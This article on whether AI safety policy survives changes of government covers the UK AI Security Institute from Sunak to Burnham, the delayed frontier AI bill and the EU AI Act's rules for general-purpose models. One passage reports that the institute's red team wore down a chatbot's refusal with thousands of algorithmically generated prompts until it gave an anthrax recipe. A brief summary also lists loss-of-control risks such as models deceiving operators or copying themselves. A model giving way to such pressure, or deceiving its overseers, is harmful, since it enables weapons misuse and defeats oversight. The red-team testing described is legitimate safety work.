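# Cross-party continuity of AI safety policy in the United Kingdom and other democracies

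## What it means for AI safety policy to survive a change of government

In November 2023, the United Kingdom's Conservative government, led by Rishi Sunak, founded the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety Institute, a state body that tests the most advanced AI models and studies their dangers. After Labour won the July 2024 general election, Keir Starmer's government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and three months later his government promised the institute a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025.

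Most of the governments that first adopted AI safety policy have since left office. In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The statement recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The UK, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia all took part. Six of those nine have since changed leaders, and France has had several prime ministers under one president.

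### Frontier AI, safety institutes and the harms in view

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a UK government definition that covers models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models of 2023 have long since fallen behind, so a government that wants to keep testing frontier AI needs access to each new generation.

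An AI safety institute is a state body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. Names differ by country and have changed. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, gave the UK institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

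"AI safety" has no agreed definition. Before the summit, the UK government defined it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which could cover almost anything. The founding paper was more specific. Its first evaluation priority was misuse, including help with cyber-crime, biological or chemical weapons, or large-scale disinformation. The second was harm to society, including manipulation, psychological damage and biased or discriminatory outputs. The institute would also test the safeguards that companies build into their models, which determined users could already break. The last priority was loss of control, where people could no longer restrain an AI system because it might deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

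### Four layers of continuity

To judge whether an AI safety policy has survived a change of government, it helps to look separately at the organisation behind it, its funding and access to models, its legal powers, and its stated purpose, because any of these can lapse while the others continue.

The survival of an organisation is the easiest kind to observe. The UK institute has existed without a break, and the Conservative technology secretary Michelle Donelan described it in a letter to a House of Lords committee as a more permanent form of an earlier taskforce (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). But a body's existence is little evidence of what it can do. The UK institute and its American equivalent both count as surviving organisations, yet an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the UK institute's budget at about £66 million a year and the American one's at $10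 million.

The government controls the institute's funding, but companies largely control its access to their models, because the founding paper provided only for voluntary information-sharing. So far the arrangement has worked well for the UK. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But this access could end without an election if a company decided to withhold its next model.

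Legal powers can let the state require a company to submit a model for testing, report an accident or delay a release. The UK institute began with no such powers, so Labour had none to repeal when it took office in 2024. Elsewhere there is more law to keep or repeal. South Korea and Japan have AI framework laws (single statutes that set general duties and institutions for AI), and the EU's AI Act binds the makers of general-purpose models.

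The stated purpose is the hardest layer to judge, because ministers tend to describe a change of purpose as no change at all. In 2023 the institute's remit included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's new name, removed bias and freedom of speech from the remit, although Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, said at the time that the institute's work "won't change". He had some grounds for saying so. In a letter to a House of Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and he kept loss of control within the institute's remit by warning of risks from "the models themselves". Even so, the institute had lost part of its original purpose.

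The reverse can also happen, with a policy's purpose surviving a change of leader before the promised law appears. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In early December 2026, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham demanded that humans always keep control of AI systems and asked companies to be open about risks and work with the institute. The only bill he promised to pass there concerns the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT providers, and the law promised in 2024 had not yet appeared.

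### Valence, position and salience

What a new government does with an inherited policy depends in part on how parties compete over the subject. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs modelled voters and parties as points on a line running from a great deal of government intervention to very little, with each voter leaning towards the nearest party. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), objected that this model fits the evidence on real electorates badly. He accepted that it describes some issues, which he called position issues (later more commonly called positional issues). On these, such as the prohibition of alcohol, voters want different outcomes and parties take sides. On a valence issue, such as corruption, nearly everybody wants the same outcome, and parties compete over who can deliver it.

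If AI safety is a valence issue, an incoming party has little reason to abolish what its opponents built. The party will more probably claim that it can run the policy better, and perhaps rename it and increase its budget. If the issue is positional, the incoming party may have promised its voters that it would abolish the policy.

Real cases tend to mix positional and valence competition. In *Party strategies*, Magyar, Wagner and Zur argue that researchers have treated the two as rival theories when they can be complementary. AI safety seems to involve both. Hardly any politician opposes human control of AI, so the goal looks like a valence issue, but parties can easily disagree about whether to impose a binding law on companies, at some cost to investment and perhaps to growth. Anyone surveying speeches about the goal would find consensus even in countries where a vote on the law might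 split parliament.

Using election surveys from the United States, Britain and West Germany, Schneider (1978) sorted issues by whether they divide people and, separately, by whether the parties offer a clear choice on them. Two parties with matching AI policies may therefore represent a public that agrees, or one that is divided but has no clear alternative to vote for.

On any issue of low salience, meaning one that gets little attention from voters and politicians, apparent agreement is weak evidence of real agreement. Parties don't oppose a policy that few people have heard of, because doing so wins no votes. Many voters have no settled opinion, and their answers to pollsters may shift once their own party takes a side. A government can also drop the policy with little political damage, because few people would notice. Under these conditions, a small testing institute inside a government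 department can survive for years without anyone having to defend it.

Attention to AI risks had grown by late 2026. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described escalating concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and mounting pressure on governments to regulate. This is a journalist's reading, not polling evidence, but if it is right, the cross-party agreement of 2023 and 2024 formed under easier conditions than it now faces.

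If voters come to care more about AI safety, cross-party agreement could weaken or strengthen. Parties, and then their voters, could move to opposed positions because parties can now win votes by disagreeing. But visible accidents can also strengthen agreement that safety matters, as air crashes do for aviation. An opposition that might have attacked the regulator can then attack the government for neglecting it instead.

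### Who can undo a policy

A party that wants to reverse a policy may be unable to do so, depending on the form of government and the legal instrument its predecessors chose.

In parliamentary systems such as those of the UK, Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada and Australia, the head of government holds office for as long as parliament allows. The governing party can replace its leader without a general election, as Labour did in 2026, and the new leader inherits the same members of parliament and, broadly, the same promises. A government with a secure majority can repeal a statute fairly quickly, but one that depends on coalition partners has to persuade them first.

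Voters in a presidential system, such as that of the United States or South Korea, elect the president separately from the legislature, for a fixed term. A new president takes over the whole executive at once but may face a hostile legislature. Presidents can therefore reverse their predecessors' instructions immediately but may be unable to change their predecessors' laws.

In France's semi-presidential system, voters elect the president directly, the president appoints a prime minister, and the National Assembly can remove that prime minister. A prime minister may lose office over the budget while the president, who represents France in the European Council, stays in office. France's frequent changes of prime minister are therefore a weaker guide to its AI policy than the same turnover would be in the United Kingdom or Japan.

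The choice of instrument matters at least as much. An administrative decision offers the weakest protection. No act of Parliament created the UK institute, so a minister could have closed it without a vote in Parliament. In the United States, an executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. A statute stands until the legislature amends or repeals it, although a government that dislikes it can underfund it, delay its detailed rules or enforce it lightly.

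An EU regulation is harder still for a single government to remove. It applies directly in every member state, and no national parliament can repeal it. To change it, the European Commission has to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, have to agree. A new German chancellor who disliked the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models could not change them alone, and the Commission, rather than the German government, enforces them.

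The more easily a new government could end a policy, the more the policy's survival shows about that government's preferences. The UK AI Safety Institute's survival in 2024 is informative about Labour's preferences, since ministers could easily have shut it. The survival of EU AI rules in Germany in 2025 is much less informative about the new chancellor's preferences, since Germany could not have repealed them alone.

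### The transitions, 2024 to 2026

A change of ruling party puts a different party in government, while a change of leader replaces the head of government with someone from the same party. French prime ministers under Emmanuel Macron fit neither description neatly, because they came from different parties but served the same president.

| Country | Date | From | To | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
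| **Change of ruling party** | | | | |
| United Kingdom | 5 July 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Keir Starmer (Labour) | General election the day before |
| United States | 20 January 2025 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) | Presidential election of November 2024 |
| Germany | 6 May 2025 | Olaf Scholz (Social Democrat) | Friedrich Merz (Christian Democrat) | Social Democrats stayed on as junior partner |
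| South Korea | 4 June 2025 | Yoon Suk Yeol (People Power Party) | Lee Jae-myung (Democratic Party) | Constitutional Court had removed Yoon in April |
| **Change of leader** | | | | |
| Japan | 1 October 2024 | Fumio Kishida | Shigeru Ishiba | Both Liberal Democrats |
| Canada | 14 March 2025 | Justin Trudeau | Mark Carney | Both Liberals; Carney won an election in April |
| Japan | 21 October 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | Sanae Takaichi | Both Liberal Democrats; the party also changed allies |
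| United Kingdom | 20 July 2026 | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham | Both Labour |
| **French prime ministers** | | | | |
| France | 9 January 2024 | Élisabeth Borne | Gabriel Attal | Both from Macron's party |
| France | 5 September 2024 | Gabriel Attal | Michel Barnier | Barnier came from the centre-right Republicans |
| France | 13 December 2024 | Michel Barnier | François Bayrou | Bayrou led a centrist ally of Macron's party |
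| France | 9 September 2025 | François Bayrou | Sébastien Lecornu | Lecornu resigned in October; Macron reappointed him |
| **No change** | | | | |
| Australia | since 23 May 2022 | | Anthony Albanese (Labor) | Won re-election in May 2025 |
| Italy | since 22 October 2022 | | Giorgia Meloni (Brothers of Italy) | |

Few of these transitions really test whether AI safety policy can survive a change of government. A real test requires a party from outside the old government to inherit a frontier AI policy that it did not help make and is able to undo. Albanese and Meloni both took office before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when there was hardly any such policy to inherit, so the Australian and Italian cases can show only whether a government keeps to its own policy. A change of leader within a party is a weaker test, although a new leader can alter priorities considerably.

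Two of the four changes of ruling party also fall short as tests of whether policy survives. In Germany, the Social Democrats sat in both governments, and the main rules on frontier models came from the EU. In South Korea, Lee inherited an AI framework law that his own party and its main rival had voted for in December 2024, half a year before he became president.

The two remaining cases, the UK in 2024 and the United States in 2025, went in different directions. Labour had campaigned for stricter rules than the Conservatives had, so the British case does not show how the institute would fare under a party that wanted looser rules. The two countries also differ in their form of government, the legal instruments they had used and the character of the incoming party, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

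## The UK institute under Sunak and Starmer, 2023 to mid-2026

### How the Conservatives built it

The institute grew out of a temporary team. In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the team. The government's general AI policy, published as a white paper that March, left AI to the existing regulators, each in its own field. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, counts 90 of these regulators in New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025). She calls the arrangement a wait-and-see stop-gap that new measures were always supposed to follow.

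General-purpose models fitted this arrangement badly, because a model that can explain chemistry, write software and give medical advice falls under no single regulator. In a statement published by UK Parliament in September 2023, ministers noted growing concern about frontier models. They had set up a central AI risk function to monitor risks with the taskforce's help and look for gaps in the existing approach.

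On 26 October 2023 Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, which he wanted to be more permanent. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that competition pushed them to build quickly. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he chose "not to rush to regulate", partly on principle, because his government would always lean towards encouraging innovation, and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The state would first learn to test models, through the new institute.

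In the institute's founding paper, the UK government treated its delay in introducing binding rules as temporary. It described a better understanding of advanced systems as "the first step", which would then inform its regulatory framework. On that view, the case for waiting would weaken as the institute learned more, whereas a preference for innovation would count against binding rules however much it learned.

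The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Ministers later said, in a statement published by UK Parliament, that its objectives included a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and a process for countries to keep working on them together. The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and also agreed to develop a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner. The UK placed the report's secretariat inside the institute, which gave the new body an international role as well as a domestic one.

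*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published by the UK government on the second day of the summit, lists the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the partners that had agreed to work with the institute. Hogarth became the institute's chair, supported by an advisory board of outside experts, according to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute therefore began with only safety testing and research, so a later government could rewrite its growth policy without changing the institute.

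The companies had to consent before the institute could test anything. Sunak said in his speech that they had already given the UK "privileged access" to their models. According to the founding paper, the government wanted its own testers because most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results.

In return for access to models, the institute could offer companies tests that drew on secret government knowledge. It had no power to block a release, so a company could share a model at little commercial risk. This probably helps explain why the voluntary arrangement started so easily.

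### The 2024 manifestos

Sunak called a general election for 4 July 2024. In *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, Tucker (2024) compared the parties' promises on AI. He found that party literature had barely mentioned the subject at the previous election in 2019. The table draws on his comparison.

| Party | Rules for AI | Uses of AI and other pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Freer innovation, combined with a claim to global leadership in AI safety | Rapid adoption in health care; twice as many civil servants with AI skills; protection for creative industries |
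| Labour | Binding rules for makers of the most powerful models; a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes | AI in medicine, especially for identifying cancer; managed adoption in public services |
| Liberal Democrat | Regulation within EU and international frameworks, with a brief mention of national rules | Citizens to help decide whether and how society adopts AI |
| Green | Regulation within EU and international frameworks, with a brief mention of national rules | Attention to ethics, the environment and working life |
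| Reform UK | None | None |

Labour went furthest on frontier AI, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservatives had sought voluntary help from the same companies. The Liberal Democrats and Greens also wanted regulation but concentrated on joining EU and international efforts.

None of the pledges that Tucker lists would have closed the institute. The Conservatives also held that they could pursue both safety and innovation. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Sunak government's reply to the consultation on its white paper, the technology secretary described the approach as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The large parties thus competed over who could make AI both safe and useful, and disagreed about whether this needed a law. Reform UK made no pledge, which shows neither support for the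 institute nor opposition to it.

Labour's victory gave it a mandate to legislate, though probably a weak one, since Tucker doubted that AI pledges would be among voters' priorities.

### What Labour kept and what it cancelled

Labour kept the institute, its place in DSIT and its chair, and later gave it more money. Sunak had started the taskforce with £100 million. Mint reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. The same column puts its budget at about £66 million a year, so the £240 million was probably a multi-year settlement. A 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, puts government backing at £360 million and staff at roughly 100. The two totals may not cover the same things, but by either one Labour spent considerably more than the Conservatives had.

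According to the same report, the institute's "red team", which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the fault and report back.

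According to The Indian Express, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting skilled people into government on lower pay than companies offer. Developers decide what to do about the findings, so these results show that the institute is useful to them but are weaker evidence that it could restrain an unwilling one.

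Labour was less generous to the computing projects it inherited. Sunak had promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative plans: £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. Ministers said the Conservatives had announced the projects without budgeting for them. In June 2025 Labour revived the Edinburgh supercomputer, committing up to £750 million.

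These cancellations affected general research infrastructure and did not reduce the institute's budget. They weaken the explanation that the institute survived because Labour kept whatever it inherited. Ministers reviewed the inherited AI programme within weeks and cut its most expensive parts, but they kept funding the institute. The institute was also much cheaper than a supercomputer, so keeping it required little sacrifice.

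### The new name and the narrower remit

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, the UK had declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and gave it more work on crime and national security. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI for fraud, cyber-attacks and images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work more closely with defence scientists and the security agencies.

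Much of this was less new than it sounded. The Conservatives had included both safety and security in the institute's scope in 2023, and its first evaluation priority was already misuse by criminals and weapons-makers. Kyle was ruling out work on freedom of speech, which the institute had never listed as an evaluation priority. He was probably trying to reassure people, especially in Washington, who suspected that "AI safety" meant policing what chatbots could say.

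Dropping bias was a real loss, because the Conservatives had counted it as part of safety. In his speech, Sunak described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped Sunak prepare the summit, was asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. He told MPs, "I think it is", in evidence published by UK Parliament. He explained that the summit team expected AI systems to spread into all social and economic processes.

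Kyle said that the sharper focus would protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. He also argued that growth depends on security, since people have to trust AI before they will use it. Hogarth supported him, saying that the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

The change drew criticism straight away. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that excluding bias could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Similar complaints continued in the House of Lords, where one speaker in a debate on 8 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), asked the government for a definition of safety that included financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks as well as physical harm.

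Kyle's decision to leave bias to other programmes in his department is sensible for many applications. A team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons is not obviously the right one to examine recruitment software. The critics have a better case on frontier models, because the institute can test them before release. Its staff are best placed to notice early if a new model treats groups of people differently, but checking for this is no longer part of their job.

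The institute kept the most extreme risks in its remit. Seventeen months after the renaming, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that it was still studying loss of control and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims people intend for it. The renaming may have made the institute easier for politicians on the right to support, since parties disagree far more about bias than about keeping biological weapons from terrorists.

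### The bill that never came

Labour began to soften its manifesto promise within two weeks of winning. The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws, contained a single line on the subject. The government said it would "seek to establish" legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for an AI law, quotes the line in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) and recalls that the government had led people to expect a draft bill by the end of 2024.

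Kyle had said that voluntary codes covered frontier AI and that Labour "would put it on a statutory footing". A critic quoted this promise in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* and wanted Parliament to establish the institute in law and give it regulatory powers over the most advanced systems.

No draft of the bill appeared in 2024. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it to align with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that Kyle now planned a larger, "comprehensive" bill, which would cover copyright as well as safety and take at least another year. Later that year the government raised the prospect of a consultation. Holmes (2026) writes in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that it had not published one by spring 2026, and contrasts this unfavourably with growth policy, where ministers had responded to the 50 recommendations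 of their AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025.

The decision to combine safety with copyright in one bill may have done as much damage as American pressure. The law firm article *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, published on Mondaq, describes how AI and copyright dominated the last stage of a data bill, as the two Houses sent the text back and forth. Musicians, authors and publishers had strong views about AI companies' use of their work, and a comprehensive bill would have given them a chance to continue the fight. Rules for a handful of frontier developers would have affected far fewer people, but those rules now had to wait for agreement on copyright.

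Holmes wanted an AI law for the whole economy, whereas Labour's manifesto had promised rules only for the makers of the most powerful models. He wrote in Computer Weekly that the government itself had indicated a need for primary legislation on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for trying out AI under relaxed rules. He thought it perverse that the government admitted this need but had not legislated in any of these areas.

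By December 2025, binding rules had supporters in both main parties. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported a campaign by more than 100 parliamentarians, with the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the former Conservative environment minister Zac Goldsmith among its leaders. Control AI, the pressure group that organised the campaign, urged Starmer to resist American pressure. Jonathan Berry, who had been AI minister when Sunak's government declined to legislate, called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, which was more than Labour was offering. DSIT replied that existing regulators already covered AI and that its framework could keep pace.

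Labour politicians were uneasy too. In a House of Commons debate that month, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah recalled that when she worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, the UK had refrained from regulating the internet in order to support innovation. She added that successive Conservative governments had not wanted to intervene in the market, and asked whether the threats from AI needed new regulation of their own. Critics cited in TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* said that the political energy of the Bletchley summit had faded and that softer, voluntary approaches had largely replaced calls for binding international action.

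The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on a narrower law, which would have compelled companies to submit their models for testing before release, had also lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister. A bill that lapses this way leaves no vote and no speech explaining the decision. The best public guide to the government's thinking is probably the evidence Narayan gave to MPs on 8 July 2026, twelve days before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer.

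In that session, which the House of Commons published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that the institute could not force companies to hand over their models. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain access to models before release. He said the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It had managed this through "state capacity", meaning the expertise of its staff, even though, he said, none of the companies was incorporated or trained its models in Britain. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.) He did not rule out a law, but said any new mechanism should be judged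 by whether it kept the access that Britain already had.

Maynard answered by citing the institute's own results. He said the institute had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim findings on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate these models and offered the committee more detail, but he accepted that the UK could not stop a model from being released. He added that Chinese developers were openly distributing very capable models over which Britain had no legal control, so the country would have to become more resilient whatever it did about testing.

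The access was also less secure than Narayan's answer suggested. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, said the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. A foreign government can therefore interrupt access, as a company can. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe the institute's way of working as under threat, because it relies on the companies' goodwill.

Whether the government was right to hold back depends on what companies would do if Britain passed a law. Narayan's record of success shows that a country can get access without one, but Britain has never tried a law, so the record does not show that one would put the access at risk. A company might withhold its models from the UK, or it might accept the tests to keep selling in a large market. Under the voluntary system, the company decides how many days the testers get. A statute could have set a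 minimum, which would have met Maynard's complaint about short testing windows but done nothing about models that developers outside British jurisdiction release to everyone.

Narayan's case for waiting also differed from Sunak's. In 2023 Sunak's government said that it did not yet know enough about AI to write a law. By 2026 Narayan, Labour's AI minister, claimed that Britain had the deepest understanding of AI models of any public body in the world, and he opposed a hasty change because the country might lose its access to them. Labour had promised in opposition to replace the voluntary system but ended up defending it.

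The government did include other legislation affecting AI in its programme. At the same hearing Blair McDougall, a business minister, discussed the Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill, which would let regulators set up "sandboxes", trials in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. He said he fully expected AI to feature heavily in them.

### The people who served both parties

Several people who shaped the policy under Sunak went on to work under Labour. The clearest case is Hogarth, who led the taskforce, chaired the institute from its launch and, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, was still its chair in July 2026.

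Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit for Sunak, moved from safety to growth under Labour, writing the AI Opportunities Action Plan and advising Starmer on AI in 2025. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and by late 2026 he was running the institute with a fellow director, Nate Burnikell. As directors, they wrote to a third prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

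These careers could have helped the policy survive. The institute depends on the confidence of a few companies and on scarce technical staff, and a new chair might have lost both. Clifford and Hogarth could also tell incoming Labour ministers first-hand what the Conservatives had built and why, which the ministers would otherwise have had to learn from a briefing.

It is harder to show that particular people caused the continuity. Labour chose to keep Hogarth and hire Clifford, but it may have done so because it already wanted the policy. Most of the institute's staff would probably have stayed anyway, since British civil servants keep their jobs whichever party wins, whereas an incoming American president appoints a new layer of senior officials. The effect of particular individuals is therefore hard to separate from that of a permanent civil service.

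The same people were also present when parts of the policy changed. Clifford had told MPs that bias was a safety risk, and he was Starmer's adviser when Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit. Hogarth chaired the institute while the promised bill was delayed and then lapsed. Experienced people therefore seem not to have been enough to protect the inherited policy's original purpose or the planned law.

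Staff continuity probably mattered more to the quality of the institute's work, and so to its access to models, than to Labour's decision to keep the institute. Governments can also easily damage that continuity by accident. When Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, Raconteur reported.

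## France, Germany and Italy on the EU's frontier AI rules, 2023 to 2026

The European Union passed a law on frontier AI while Britain was still promising one. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep binding rules on the most capable models out of the law, but the rules were included and are still in force. Since November 2023 Germany has changed its ruling party, France has had four more prime ministers, and Giorgia Meloni has stayed in office in Italy.

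### The rules for general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It divides them into two tiers, mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model belongs to the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and stricter duties apply.

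The upper tier is the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. It covers the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission can also add models that have equivalent capabilities but needed less computation. A maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria, under the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the maker can then contest the classification by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

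All makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. *General-Purpose AI Models*, an unofficial guide to the Act, lists four further duties for the upper tier: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity.

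In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out how companies can meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every maker, and its chapter on safety and security is only for the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

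The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and makers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company under this chapter up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, that would be slightly less than €400 million on 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, a power the UK institute has never had.

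### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and focused on uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add binding duties for "foundation models", then the usual term for general-purpose models. In November, when Parliament, the Commission and the Council were in the last stage of negotiations, Euractiv reported that French opposition to any regulation of foundation models, with German and Italian support, had put the whole law at risk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reproduces part of Euractiv's coverage.

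The three governments set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal diplomatic proposal that commits nobody. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

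The mandatory part would only require each developer to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits, its intended use and the results of safety tests. Developers would base the contents on their own best practice. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period and did not correct the problem, governments could study the failures and then design a system of penalties. The three governments also explicitly rejected a two-tier approach.

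The three governments had little in common politically. Olaf Scholz's coalition in Germany consisted of his Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. Emmanuel Macron's centrists governed France without a majority under Élisabeth Borne. Meloni's Brothers of Italy led a right-wing coalition with the League and Forza Italia. Germany's lead ministers on the question were Robert Habeck, a Green, and Volker Wissing, a Free Democrat. Wissing told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

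Opposition also came from across party lines. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament for Germany's Christian Democrats (CDU), then in opposition in Berlin, rejected the proposal. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was already asking for. One parliamentary official described the paper to Euractiv as "a declaration of war". Agnès Callamard, head of Amnesty International, urged the three governments not to give in to the industry's claims that regulation would curb innovation, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023).

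Many observers attributed the paper to the interests of two companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both had argued against regulating foundation models, according to TIME. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that Aleph Alpha had money from the German companies SAP and Bosch and enthusiastic support from the German government. Cédric O, a close ally of Macron and his digital minister until 2022, handled Mistral's lobbying.

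This evidence makes the companies' influence plausible without proving that it was decisive. Italy signed although it had no developer of similar prominence. European industry more broadly had also lobbied against the rules, and a government could sincerely believe, as Rishi Sunak was arguing in London, that it was too early to write detailed law for a technology that had become famous only a year earlier.

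### What the compromise kept

Negotiators reached a deal in the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. It went against the three governments on most points.

| | The three governments' proposal | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Publish a model card | Legal duties for all general-purpose models, with more for the most capable |
| Tiers | One | Two |
| Codes | The main instrument | A voluntary way of showing compliance with the law |
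| Oversight | A body that could check model cards | The Commission, which can evaluate, restrict or recall models |
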